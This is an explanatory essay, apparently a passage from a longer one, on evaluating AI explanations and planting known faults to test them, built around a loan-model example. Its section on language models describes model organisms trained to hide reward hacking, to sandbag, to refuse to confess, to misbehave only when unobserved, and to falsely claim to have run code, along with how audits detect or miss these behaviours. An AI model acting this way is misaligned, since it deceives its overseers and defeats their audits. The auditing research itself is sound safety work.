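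Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the answer. A person can verify a route through a maze by tracing it, but nobody can verify a loan prediction that way. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that an explanation can also help through its correlations with the answer, the features and the outcome. If the model is often wrong when its explanation cites postcode, a loan officer who has noticed this can use the explanation as a warning. This is a good reply in principle, but the officer needs feedback on many past cases to learn the pattern.

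Other work from the same group is about finding information that people leave unused. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes focusing explanations on signals that the AI uses and people neglect. In one experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the attainable information value and people's unaided decisions about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained 30%, less than half of what they would have achieved by copying the AI. *ComplLLM* trains a language model to find neglected signals in text and explain them.

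A better model does not always help people make better judgements. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that benchmark scores measure an AI's value on its own, whereas people who use AI advice need to know the value of combining its information with their own. If a new model corrects only mistakes that loan officers never make, it scores higher but helps them no more than the old model did.

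### What the method requires

To calculate the losses, researchers must record what each person would have decided alone, and the person must consider the model's answer before making a final decision. Someone who ignores every answer has a reliance level of zero, but this doesn't show how they would respond to answers they had read.

Researchers must also estimate how often the model and the person are right about each kind of case. The example had only two kinds, but real applications all differ. If a researcher treats every application as its own kind, the model will have been either always or never right about each kind, and the imaginary rational user will pick the right answer every time. In the example, this would raise the benchmark from 0.80 to 0.87 and the restricted benchmark from 0.77 to 0.84. Reliance loss would fall from 30% to 18%, and discrimination loss would rise from 90%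 to 94%.

Guo and colleagues used this generous benchmark in their main analysis, which could have exaggerated the importance of poor discrimination in the LSAT experiment. They therefore repeated the calculations after grouping similar cases and checking the estimates on held-out data. Poor discrimination was still the main source of loss, and their conclusions about the other two experiments also held.

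The method only allows a choice between the person's answer and the model's. This covers every option for a yes-or-no loan decision, but on the LSAT a person could reject both answers and pick a third. Guo and colleagues also note that the method doesn't suit tasks where the answer is a number and people may settle on one between their own and the model's. Discrimination loss also doesn't show whether people misjudged the model's accuracy or their own.

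Somebody must also set the payoffs, which can change the rational choice. Suppose that whenever the model and the officer disagree about a self-employed applicant, the model recommends refusing and the officer recommends lending. The model is right in a quarter of these cases, so a loan has a 25% chance of default. If only the number of correct decisions counts, the rational user lends. If a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 10%, so the rational user follows the model. Where the payoffs are uncertain, Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest repeating the calculation over a range of payoffs and reporting the worst case.

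Participants need to know the payoffs too. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers can't call participants' decisions worse or biased if the scoring depends on information the participants never received. An officer told to be accurate, for example, isn't wrong to ignore the cost of defaults. The paper also addresses the criticism that holding people to one clear set of values can be harmful. It replies that researchers who don't want to impose such a standard can describe people's decisions but should not grade them.

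Readers of *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* raised a related objection in the comments. One imagined a model that rejects a trans applicant whose job is less secure because they are trans. The loan officer learns this and grants the loan for that reason. If the payoff counts only repayments, the explanation may have made the decision worse, but the officer acted on a value that the payoff left out. The post's author agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers have misspecified the decision problem. The same applies to an officer who overrules the bank's model because it refuses everyone in the north.

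## Planting known defects to create ground truth

A loan officer who overrules the bank's model because it refuses everyone in the north is judging the model, and repayment records can't show whether that judgement is right. A researcher can check it only by knowing what is wrong with the model, and one way to know is to plant the fault. The researcher trains a fault into a model, confirms that it affects the model's decisions, and gives an explanation of the model to people, or to a program that stands in for them, to test whether they find the fault or reject the model.

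The bank could train a model on invented loans in which every northerner defaults. To confirm that the model had learned this rule, the bank would take southern applicants whom the model accepts, change only their addresses to northern ones, and count how many the model now refuses. It could also train a second model on loans in which northerners default no more often than anyone else. If officers see both models through the same screens, their trust should differ between the two. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues proposed this test for warranted trust. Unlike the bail study, it doesn't rely on a panel's opinion for the right answer.

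### LIME's simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues used this approach in 2016 to test LIME on classifiers that sorted book and DVD reviews into positive and negative. They randomly chose a quarter of the features to declare untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user who knew which features were untrustworthy then used an explanation of up to ten features to decide whether to trust each prediction.

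LIME gives each word a weight, and the sum of the weights approximates the classifier's output. Suppose a sum above zero means "positive", and the weights for a review are 0.30 for "excellent", 0.15 for "plot" and −0.20 for "boring". The sum is 0.25. If "plot" is untrustworthy, the simulated user removes it, and the sum falls to 0.10. This is still positive, so the user trusts the prediction. If "excellent" is untrustworthy, removing it lowers the sum to −0.05. The prediction changes to "negative", so the user distrusts the original prediction.

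Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with three other methods. Parzen also produced weights, and its users followed the same rule as LIME's. The greedy method removed the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changed, and the random method picked ten words by chance. These two gave no weights, so their users distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word. LIME had the highest F1 score for every classifier on both datasets. This score combines the share of trusted predictions that deserved trust with the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusted.

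The rules favoured LIME over the greedy and random methods. When a quarter of all words are untrustworthy, ten randomly chosen words include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Users of random explanations therefore distrusted nearly every prediction, regardless of what the classifier was doing. Users of LIME would also have distrusted about 94% of predictions under the harsher rule with ten-word explanations, because the untrustworthy words were selected at random. The greedy method measures each word's influence to choose which to remove, so the researchers could have given its users weights too.

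LIME's lead over parzen doesn't have this problem, because both sets of users followed the same rule. But that rule closely resembles the one that produced the labels, since both depend on whether a prediction changes when the untrustworthy words are removed. The simulation therefore mainly tests how well LIME's weights predict the effect of deleting words, and does not show whether a person would recognise an untrustworthy word.

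### Choosing between two classifiers

In another simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues planted the fault in the training data. They added ten artificial features, each of which appeared in 10% of the examples in one class and 20% of those in the other. In the final test data, each appeared in 10% of both classes, so a classifier that had learned to rely on them would perform worse on that data.

They then trained pairs of classifiers whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1% on validation data but by at least 5% on test data, so validation scores were no help in choosing between them. The simulated user read explanations of a few cases, marked any artificial features that appeared, and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better classifier more often with LIME than with the greedy method, and did best when an algorithm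 selected a varied set of cases. With parzen, the user did only slightly better than chance.

This user recognised an artificial feature on sight, which real people may not do. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore recruited online workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. The workers judged which of the two classifiers of messages about atheism and Christianity would do better in the real world. The uncleaned classifier had the higher test score but did worse on new web pages. The workers saw six messages with up to six highlighted words for each classifier, side by side.

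Each kind of explanation was tested with 100 workers. They were good at choosing the cleaned classifier in every version of the experiment, and best with LIME and a varied set of messages. The explanations helped because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. The workers also had two classifiers to compare, whereas the bank's board may have only one and must decide whether it is good enough.

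For a third test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. The researchers then showed ten photographs and the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

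The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with explanations that highlighted the regions behind each answer, and answered again:

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted the classifier** | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| **Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature** | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

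Some of the rise from 12 to 25 may come from asking the students twice. Seeing the same ten photographs again, two of which the model had obviously misclassified, could have led some students to notice the snow without any explanation, and the study had no control group to check this.

The loss of trust is harder to interpret because the students saw no sound classifier. Suppose the bank tests two explanations on its officers:

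| | Approve the faulty model | Approve the sound twin |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation A** | 10% | 15% |
| **Explanation B** | 10% | 80% |

Explanation A makes officers reject almost any model, while explanation B helps them tell the faulty model from the sound one. If the bank tested only the faulty model, the two explanations would look equally good.

### Faults that people do not expect

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared sound models with faulty ones, which they had trained on data containing a spurious signal. A spurious signal is a feature that goes with a class in the training data but has no real connection to it. The researchers used a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in the pre-puberty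 group, then trained a model to estimate bone age. They similarly planted signals in knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

To confirm that a model had learned the signal, they calculated a spurious score. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the target class, added the signal, and measured the fraction that the model then assigned to that class. If adding the tag to 200 such X-rays changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180, its score is 0.9. They classified models that scored above 0.85 for one of the signals as faulty, and those that scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class as sound.

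This gave the researchers a correct explanation to compare others with. If the tag decides the answer, a heat map of the pixels that mattered should highlight only the tag. They measured how similar each method's maps were to this ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical and values from 0.5 to 0.7 mean moderately similar. For images that contained the tag, the results were as follows:

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
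|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input gradient** | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| **SmoothGrad** | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| **Integrated gradients** | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| **Guided backpropagation** | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag for both the faulty models and the sound ones, which ignore it, so the columns for the faulty models alone don't show that the methods work. For dogs, the input gradient matched the ideal map slightly better when the model was sound. A user who saw a highlighted tag could easily reject a good model. The maps also did not reveal the blur. On hand X-rays, their similarity to the ideal map for that fault was only 0.13 to 0.21.

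All these figures apply only when the user looks at images containing the signal. On ordinary hand X-rays, the maps of faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert a user to an unknown fault, although on their own scale values below 0.4 mean that the maps differed considerably. A better reason for their conclusion is that a user normally has no sound version of the model to compare with, and a difference in maps doesn't in itself show which model is faulty.

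They also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's answer depends on a concept defined by example images that the user supplies. TCAV detected the faulty model's reliance on the tag when the researchers supplied images of tags. When they supplied only medically relevant concepts, such as parts of the hand, they could not distinguish the faulty model from the sound one. They then tried a method that generates concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

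Finally, they asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model of dog breeds for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The median ratings were:

| | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictions only** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
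| **SmoothGrad** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **TCAV** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Ranking of influential training images** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model, which is true if rejection means a median below 3. But even without a warning, the median with SmoothGrad and TCAV was one point lower for the faulty model than for the sound one, while with predictions alone the two medians were the same. Explanations seem to have made people more hesitant about the faulty model without leading most of them to reject it. People who saw the ranking of training images gave both models a 3, which suggests they were cautious in general.

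The paper calls the participants practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. Experts might have done better.

The contrast with the husky study probably comes more from the faults than from the explanations. Snow is easy to see and name, and 12 of the 27 students had thought of the background before they saw any explanation. If none of the ten photographs had contained snow, no heat map could have highlighted it. Similarly, a bank that inspects explanations only for southern applicants can't see a fault that affects only applicants from elsewhere.

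### An explanation that gives the answer away

People may miss a fault because the explanation lacks the necessary information or because they cannot use the information it contains. To distinguish between these possibilities, *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) included an artificial "oracle" explanation that always contained the answer.

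In one study, researchers trained two models to detect buses and trains. One learned from correctly labelled images. For the other, every image labelled as a bus or train actually showed a car, van or truck, so it learned to detect those vehicles instead. Participants, who all had some experience of machine learning, saw 32 practice images with both models' answers. They then answered 15 questions about which model to deploy or which was more likely to be right about a given image.

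The oracle explanation followed a rule. If a model detected a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle where there was one. If the model detected neither, its map highlighted some other object. The difference between the two maps always showed which model was right, but the researchers did not tell participants the rule.

Without explanations, participants gave 67.8% correct answers. With explanations, the results were:

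| | Explanations for practice images only | Explanations for practice and test images |
|---|---|---|
| **SmoothGrad** | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| **GradCAM** | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| **Oracle explanation** | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of these differs significantly from 67.8% after correction for multiple tests. But the study had only 42 participants, after the researchers excluded one, spread over seven groups. The published confidence intervals, about ±10 percentage points, are what you get by treating all 90 answers from a group of six people as independent. People differ in ability, so the real uncertainty is larger, and the study can't rule out that the oracle explanation helps a good deal.

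The study does show that an explanation can contain the answer without making it obvious, and that people can identify a fault without knowing which answers it affects. Participants who saw the oracle explanation still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, but they were more likely to describe the fault. Of this group, 41.7% mentioned that one model wrongly responded to cars, compared with 16.7% of those who saw no explanation and 12.5% of those who saw ordinary maps.

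### Language models with hidden behaviours

Researchers now also plant faults in language models. They call such a model a "model organism", after the laboratory animals biologists study, and the search for its fault an "alignment audit". The faults are often patterns of behaviour, so there may be no single feature for an explanation to highlight.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 audit in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring used in training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective examined the model with auditing tools, and three found it. With only four teams, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%. In another 2025 audit, auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify those that deliberately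 underperformed.

A human team cannot repeat an audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models for an automated auditor to examine. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour they trained four versions of the same base model. Two learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and two from invented documents that described it. In each pair, they used a weaker method to train one model not to confess and a stronger method to train the other.

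To check that the models had learned the behaviours, the researchers tested each one in 50 situations designed to bring out its behaviour. Each of the 56 models showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

The auditor was a language model that could hold conversations with the target and, in some runs, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. There were 16 runs for each model and tool:

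| Auditor's access | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| **Conversation only** | 35.5% |
| **Conversation and a tool that steers the model's internal activity towards honesty** | 22.3% |
| **Conversation and a tool that forces the first words of many answers** | 51.6% |
| **Conversation and a tool that makes the model write many user messages** | 53.2% |
| **Conversation and a tool that makes the model continue many pieces of plain text** | 58.0% |

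The three most successful tools treat the model as a black box. Tools that read or change its internal activity did less well, though they sometimes helped. For instance, when the auditor could only talk to one model, it found that model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 8 runs with a tool that listed features active inside the model, and in 15 with the plain-text tool.

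The auditor often failed to use good evidence, much as people did with the oracle explanation. One model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the auditor had summaries that described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for excessive agreement with the user. The honesty tool also produced false alarms, since steered models often reported faults they did not have.

The success rates are hard to apply to an ordinary audit because every model had a planted fault and the auditor was told to identify it. Without sound models, the test can't show how often the auditor would report a fault in a model that has none. The limit of ten guesses is also generous, since an auditor who knew the list of 14 behaviours could succeed in 71% of runs by naming ten at random, without asking a question. This could affect future tests because the behaviours and models are public.

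A later paper, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), reports that a new method of steering towards honesty raised success rates from 42% to 44% without steering to about 83% to 91% on the benchmark models that learned from documents. These were the easier models, however, and the plain-text tool in the original study had already reached 86.6% and 82.6% on them. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool in the original study beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

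### Finding a behaviour without its trigger

Behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances is hard to find by talking to the model. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. Under those instructions, for example, one model stopped warning users about dangers evident in their questions. Each of the five had a counterpart that behaved well under the same instructions.

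The researchers first tried ten known methods of provoking bad behaviour, collecting 100 answers from each model for each method. The faulty and sound models showed the behaviour at indistinguishable rates, so an auditor relying on these tests could not have told which model in a pair was faulty.

They then trained both twins a little further on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, but let only a small share of the parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour needs only a slight change to show it everywhere, while the sound twin has to learn it. For most of the behaviours, the gap between the twins was largest when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change. If too many could change, both twins learned the behaviour, and if too few could, neither did.

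Kane and colleagues divided a model's score after training only some of its parameters by its score after training all of them, so that they could compare behaviours that are not equally easy to learn. They used this ratio on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a widely available model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code, a fault nobody had planted. With 5% of the parameters trained, the ratio was 0.64 for these false claims and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model.

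To use the method, an auditor doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour but does need examples of the behaviour. An auditor who never suspected false claims about code would not have tested for them, just as a TCAV user has to think of the hospital tag before testing for it. Kane and colleagues say they have not established how often the method misses a fault or raises a false alarm.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

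One objection to all these experiments is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training on a narrow topic changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a natural fault may be more diffuse. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of models trained to believe false facts, found that asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often exposed the planted one. This may be because the training documents described the fact as surprising. If so, the question would not help find a fault that nobody had written documents about.

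The way researchers plant a fault affects how often an auditor finds it. Averaged over all tools in AuditBench, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. Sheshadri and colleagues respond that researchers should test tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which type is most like a future model with a natural fault. Kane and colleagues address the problem more directly by testing on natural faults, but they cover only two such behaviours.

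If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, a method's failure to find them is more informative than its success. A method that misses a blurred background when researchers have made a model depend on it will probably miss subtler natural signals too. But planted faults are not always easier to find, since AuditBench models were trained not to confess to their faults, unlike a bank's model that refuses loans to northerners because of old lending data.

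### Whether the model learned the intended fault

A second objection is that the model may have learned something other than what the researchers intended. The bank might try to plant a rule about the north but get a model that refuses only customers of one northern branch. An officer who correctly described the branch rule would then lose a point.

Checking the model's behaviour is the main defence. Changing only the address, as the bank does, would reveal if the model relied on the branch instead. The spurious score works in the same way, although its cut-offs exclude models that score between 0.1 and 0.85. A real model may well use a spurious signal in only some cases, and experiments on clear-cut models provide little evidence about whether people would notice.

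Training a defect into a model can also change its other behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that such a model should show the target behaviour reliably and keep its general abilities. The paper considers five properties, including general conversational ability, and says that Marks and colleagues' audit reported only one of them, the rate of the target behaviour. If a faulty model also writes worse than its defect-free twin, people could reject it for its writing without finding the defect.

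*Did you lie?* (2026) surveyed seven families of language models with planted defects and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs supposed to drive their behaviour. They might only have learned to respond in a certain way. This is a serious problem for testing a lie detector, since a model that doesn't believe its answer is false is not lying. It matters much less if the contract concerns behaviour, such as not inventing citations, because a model that invents them breaks the contract whatever it believes.

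### What an audit can miss

Finding one fault doesn't rule out others. Adebayo and colleagues' sound models were sound with respect to three signals, but might have relied on a fourth. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove faults that their base model already had, so an auditor could report a real problem and still fail because it was not the planted one.

The best reply is to make a narrower claim. A contract limits what researchers have to verify, so the bank can show that a twin does not use addresses without showing that it has no faults. An officer who approves the twin on that basis has reason to trust it to ignore addresses, but not in every other respect.

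Planted faults can also help estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose the bank plants ten faults in a model, and its auditors find eight of them along with four that nobody planted. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the auditors have found about 80% of them, so the model had about five and about one remains. If natural faults are only half as likely to be found, the auditors have found about 40% of them, so the model had about ten and about six remain.

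## Validating the scores used to judge explanations

A researcher who plants a fault in a model knows part of what a correct explanation should mention, but nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary neural network. Researchers therefore often use a quality estimator, a formula that scores an explanation without comparing it with a correct one. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of 362 sources, found more than 400 ways of scoring explanations and grouped them into 41 kinds. A faulty score may lead people to choose a poor explanation method, so the scores need testing too.

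### Removing features in order

Many estimators remove features from a case and record how the model's output changes. Suppose the bank has a second model, which computes a risk score:

risk = 0.50 − 0.05 × monthly income + 0.02 × debts + 0.30 if the applicant lives in the north

Income and debts are in thousands of euros, and the model ignores missed payments. A northerner who earns €2,000 a month, owes €10,000 and has missed one payment has a risk of 0.50 − 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.90. Three explanations rank the features from most to least important:

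- A: postcode, income, debts, missed payments
- B: postcode, debts, income, missed payments
- C: missed payments, debts, income, postcode

The model needs a value for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing its value with another, such as the average. Suppose the average applicant earns €4,000 and owes €8,000, and 30% of applicants live in the north, so the average for postcode is 0.3. The bank follows explanation A and replaces postcode first, which lowers the risk by 0.21 to 0.69. Replacing income next lowers it to 0.59, and replacing debts lowers it to 0.55. Replacing missed payments does not change it.

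If an explanation puts the most influential features first, the output should fall quickly. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the formula for a common score of this kind, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For a single case it is

AOPC = [(f₀ − f₁) + (f₀ − f₂) + … + (f₀ − f_L)] ÷ (L + 1),

where f₀ is the original output, f₁ the output after one replacement, and L the number of replacements. For explanation A, this gives (0.21 + 0.31 + 0.35 + 0.35) ÷ 5 = 0.244.

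| Explanation | Risk after 1 replacement | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.244 |
| **B** | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.232 |
| **C** | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.106 |

Explanation A wins narrowly, and explanation C does badly because it starts with a feature that the model ignores.

### How the replacement value changes the result

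Now suppose the bank replaces each value with zero, which for postcode means the south. Replacing income then raises the risk by 0.10 instead of lowering it, and replacing debts lowers it by 0.20. The scores become 0.26 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.14 for C. B now ranks above A, and C is still last, although neither the model nor the explanations have changed.

Both replacements are reasonable. Using averages shows why this applicant looks riskier than a typical one, and the main difference after postcode is the low income. Replacing values with zeros compares the applicant with someone who has neither income nor debts, where debts matter more.

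A replacement can also produce a case that could never occur, such as an applicant who lives 30% in the north. The model's answer to such a case may be a poor guide to how it treats real people. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a faithful attribution (a set of scores for each feature's influence). The scores must predict how the model's output changes when the input is altered, and the model's training must have covered such altered inputs. A developer can train a new model to meet the second condition, but a bank that buys a finished black box usually can't.

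A dishonest developer could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but applies a harmless rule whenever it detects an artificial case. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) found that models designed to fool the explanation methods LIME and SHAP also fooled two estimators that work by altering features, so the explanation and its score were wrong for the same reason.

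Estimators can also disagree because they measure different things. Comprehensiveness is the drop in a model's output after removing the features an explanation names, and it should be large for a good explanation. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those features, and it should be small. The bank's first model refuses applicants for either a northern postcode or heavy debts alone. Suppose an applicant has both, and the explanation names only postcode. The model still refuses if the bank keeps only the postcode, so sufficiency is perfect, but it also refuses if the bank removes only the postcode, so comprehensiveness is zero.

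Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two estimators can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Either can also reverse the ranking given by infidelity, which measures how badly an attribution predicts changes in the output. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because someone still has to choose which cases to compare, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

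Shanklin and colleagues try to justify these choices by the explanation's purpose. American law requires lenders to give the principal reasons when they refuse an applicant, and one US bank has proposed a procedure for selecting them. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others unresolved. For explaining a refusal, a comparison with accepted applicants seems easier to defend than one with an imaginary person who has no income.

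### The challenge of unverifiability

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, describe the scoring of explanations as a chain. A model f gives an answer ŷ for an input x, an explanation method Φ explains the answer, and an estimator Ψ turns the explanation into a score q:

q = Ψ(Φ, x, f, ŷ)

Researchers can check a model's answers against labels, but they have no labels for its explanations. Some argue that if nobody can verify an explanation, nobody can verify a score that depends on it, and they call this the challenge of unverifiability.

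Anyone with access to the model can check the arithmetic behind a score of 0.244 by recomputing it, but nobody can check whether a higher score means a more correct explanation of a real black box. That depends on whether the estimator is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Like a trust questionnaire, an estimator can be reliable, giving consistent results, without being valid.

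Hedström and colleagues concentrate on reliability because, unlike validity, it can be tested without knowing the correct answer. They call the testing of estimators meta-evaluation and their method for it MetaQuantus.

### How MetaQuantus works

MetaQuantus changes the input or the model and measures how the estimator's scores change. A good estimator's scores should hardly move after a minor change, which leaves the model's answer the same, but should change clearly after a disruptive one, which alters the answer. For images, a minor change might add a random amount between −0.001 and 0.001 to each pixel, while a disruptive change might add an amount between 0 and 1. To change the model, MetaQuantus multiplies the weights by random numbers, which are very close to 1 for a minor change and widely scattered around 1 for a disruptive one.

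They repeat each change K times and calculate two quantities. Intra-consistency (IAC) compares the scores before and after a change with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether scores have tended to move in one direction. The test gives a p-value, which is low if they have, and IAC is the average over the repetitions:

IAC = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) ÷ K

Inter-consistency (IEC) compares several explanation methods on several inputs. After a minor change, IEC is the share of cases in which a method keeps its rank. Suppose explanations A, B and C score 0.244, 0.232 and 0.106, and after a minor change to the applicant they score 0.240, 0.241 and 0.107. Only C keeps its rank, so IEC is 1/3. After a disruptive change, IEC is the share of cases in which the score gets worse.

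The final score, meta-consistency (MC), is an average of four numbers:

MC = [IAC(minor) + (1 − IAC(disruptive)) + IEC(minor) + IEC(disruptive)] ÷ 4

A perfect estimator would score 1. Hedström and colleagues tested ten estimators on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with three explanation methods. These are the results for five of them. The two IEC columns come from changes to the images, and the last column averages the results for changes to the images and to the model:

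| Estimator | What it measures | IEC, minor | IEC, disruptive | Average MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pixel-Flipping** | How fast the output falls as pixels are replaced in order | 0.707 | 0.574 | 0.698 |
| **Model Parameter Randomisation** | How much the explanation changes when the model's weights do | 0.967 | 0.720 | 0.697 |
| **Complexity** | How spread out the explanation is | 1.000 | 0.225 | 0.562 |
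| **Pointing-Game** | Whether the top-ranked pixel lies on the object | 0.903 | 0.196 | 0.537 |
| **Faithfulness Correlation** | How well attributions match changes in output | 0.342 | 0.470 | 0.480 |

No estimator scored close to 1. Pixel-Flipping, which works much like the removal score in the bank example, had the highest average score. Its lead over Model Parameter Randomisation is far smaller than the reported uncertainty. Hedström and colleagues suggest that Pointing-Game reacts poorly to disruption because the object often fills much of the picture, so even a bad explanation can hit it.

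After minor changes, Faithfulness Correlation ranked the three explanation methods about as consistently as chance would. It scored 0.342, and a random reshuffle of three methods leaves each in its old place one time in three.

The IAC for minor changes also has a weakness. If noise moves scores up as often as down, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages about 0.5 whether the individual scores move slightly or wildly. On ImageNet, 15 of the 20 values lie between 0.45 and 0.59, so this part of the MC is little help in identifying stable estimators.

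### Reliable scores that measure the wrong thing

Suppose an estimator returns the model's confidence in its original answer, plus 0.01 if the explanation came from SHAP. Minor noise would barely change this score, and SHAP would always rank first. Disruptive noise would change the model's answer, so confidence in the original one would nearly always fall, lowering the score. The estimator would therefore do very well in MetaQuantus, even though it does not use the content of the explanation.

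Less contrived estimators can have a similar fault. SHAP's attributions are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for a set of comparison cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some researchers also use this sum to measure faithfulness, a test that complete methods pass trivially. With the average applicant as the comparison, the northerner's attributions should add up to 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. An explanation that assigned all 0.35 to missed payments would get a perfect score, even though the model doesn't use them.

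Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable estimator need not be valid. A poor result on MetaQuantus can therefore be a reason to reject an estimator, but a good result is a much weaker reason to trust it.

### Disagreement among estimators

The problem had already appeared when Tomsett and colleagues tested estimators for saliency maps, which show how relevant each pixel of an image is to a classifier's output. They used one neural network, with 86% accuracy, and 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They compared four explanation methods with a plain edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the classifier.

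When they replaced the most relevant pixels first with the average colour, gradient × input scored best. With random colours, SHAP scored best. They also replaced the least relevant pixels first, which should make the output fall slowly if the map is good. This almost reversed the ranking. The edge detector was among the best, partly because it marks flat patches of colour as irrelevant, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information.

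To check whether an estimator ranked the methods consistently from one image to the next, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the same ranking for every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37.

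α can be low even when an estimator is sound, because one explanation method may really be better for frogs and another for trucks. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats a constant ranking as ideal for choosing one method for future use. That is a reasonable aim, but a valid estimator need not produce a constant ranking. When α is low, whatever the cause, a method's average score is a poor guide to whether its explanation of the next image will be good.

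The comparison between estimators is more damaging. Tomsett and colleagues measured how AOPC, when the most relevant pixels are replaced first, correlates with faithfulness, a score based on replacing pixels one at a time. Across images, the correlation ranged from 0.00 for SHAP's maps to 0.34 for sensitivity analysis maps. The same version of AOPC correlated at between 0.11 and 0.77 with the version that replaces the least relevant pixels first. A low score is good in that second version, so a positive correlation means that maps which did well on one version tended to do badly on the other. Perhaps the classifier loses confidence easily on some images, whichever pixels change.

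The study covers only one classifier and one dataset. It claims that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

### Scores and usefulness to people

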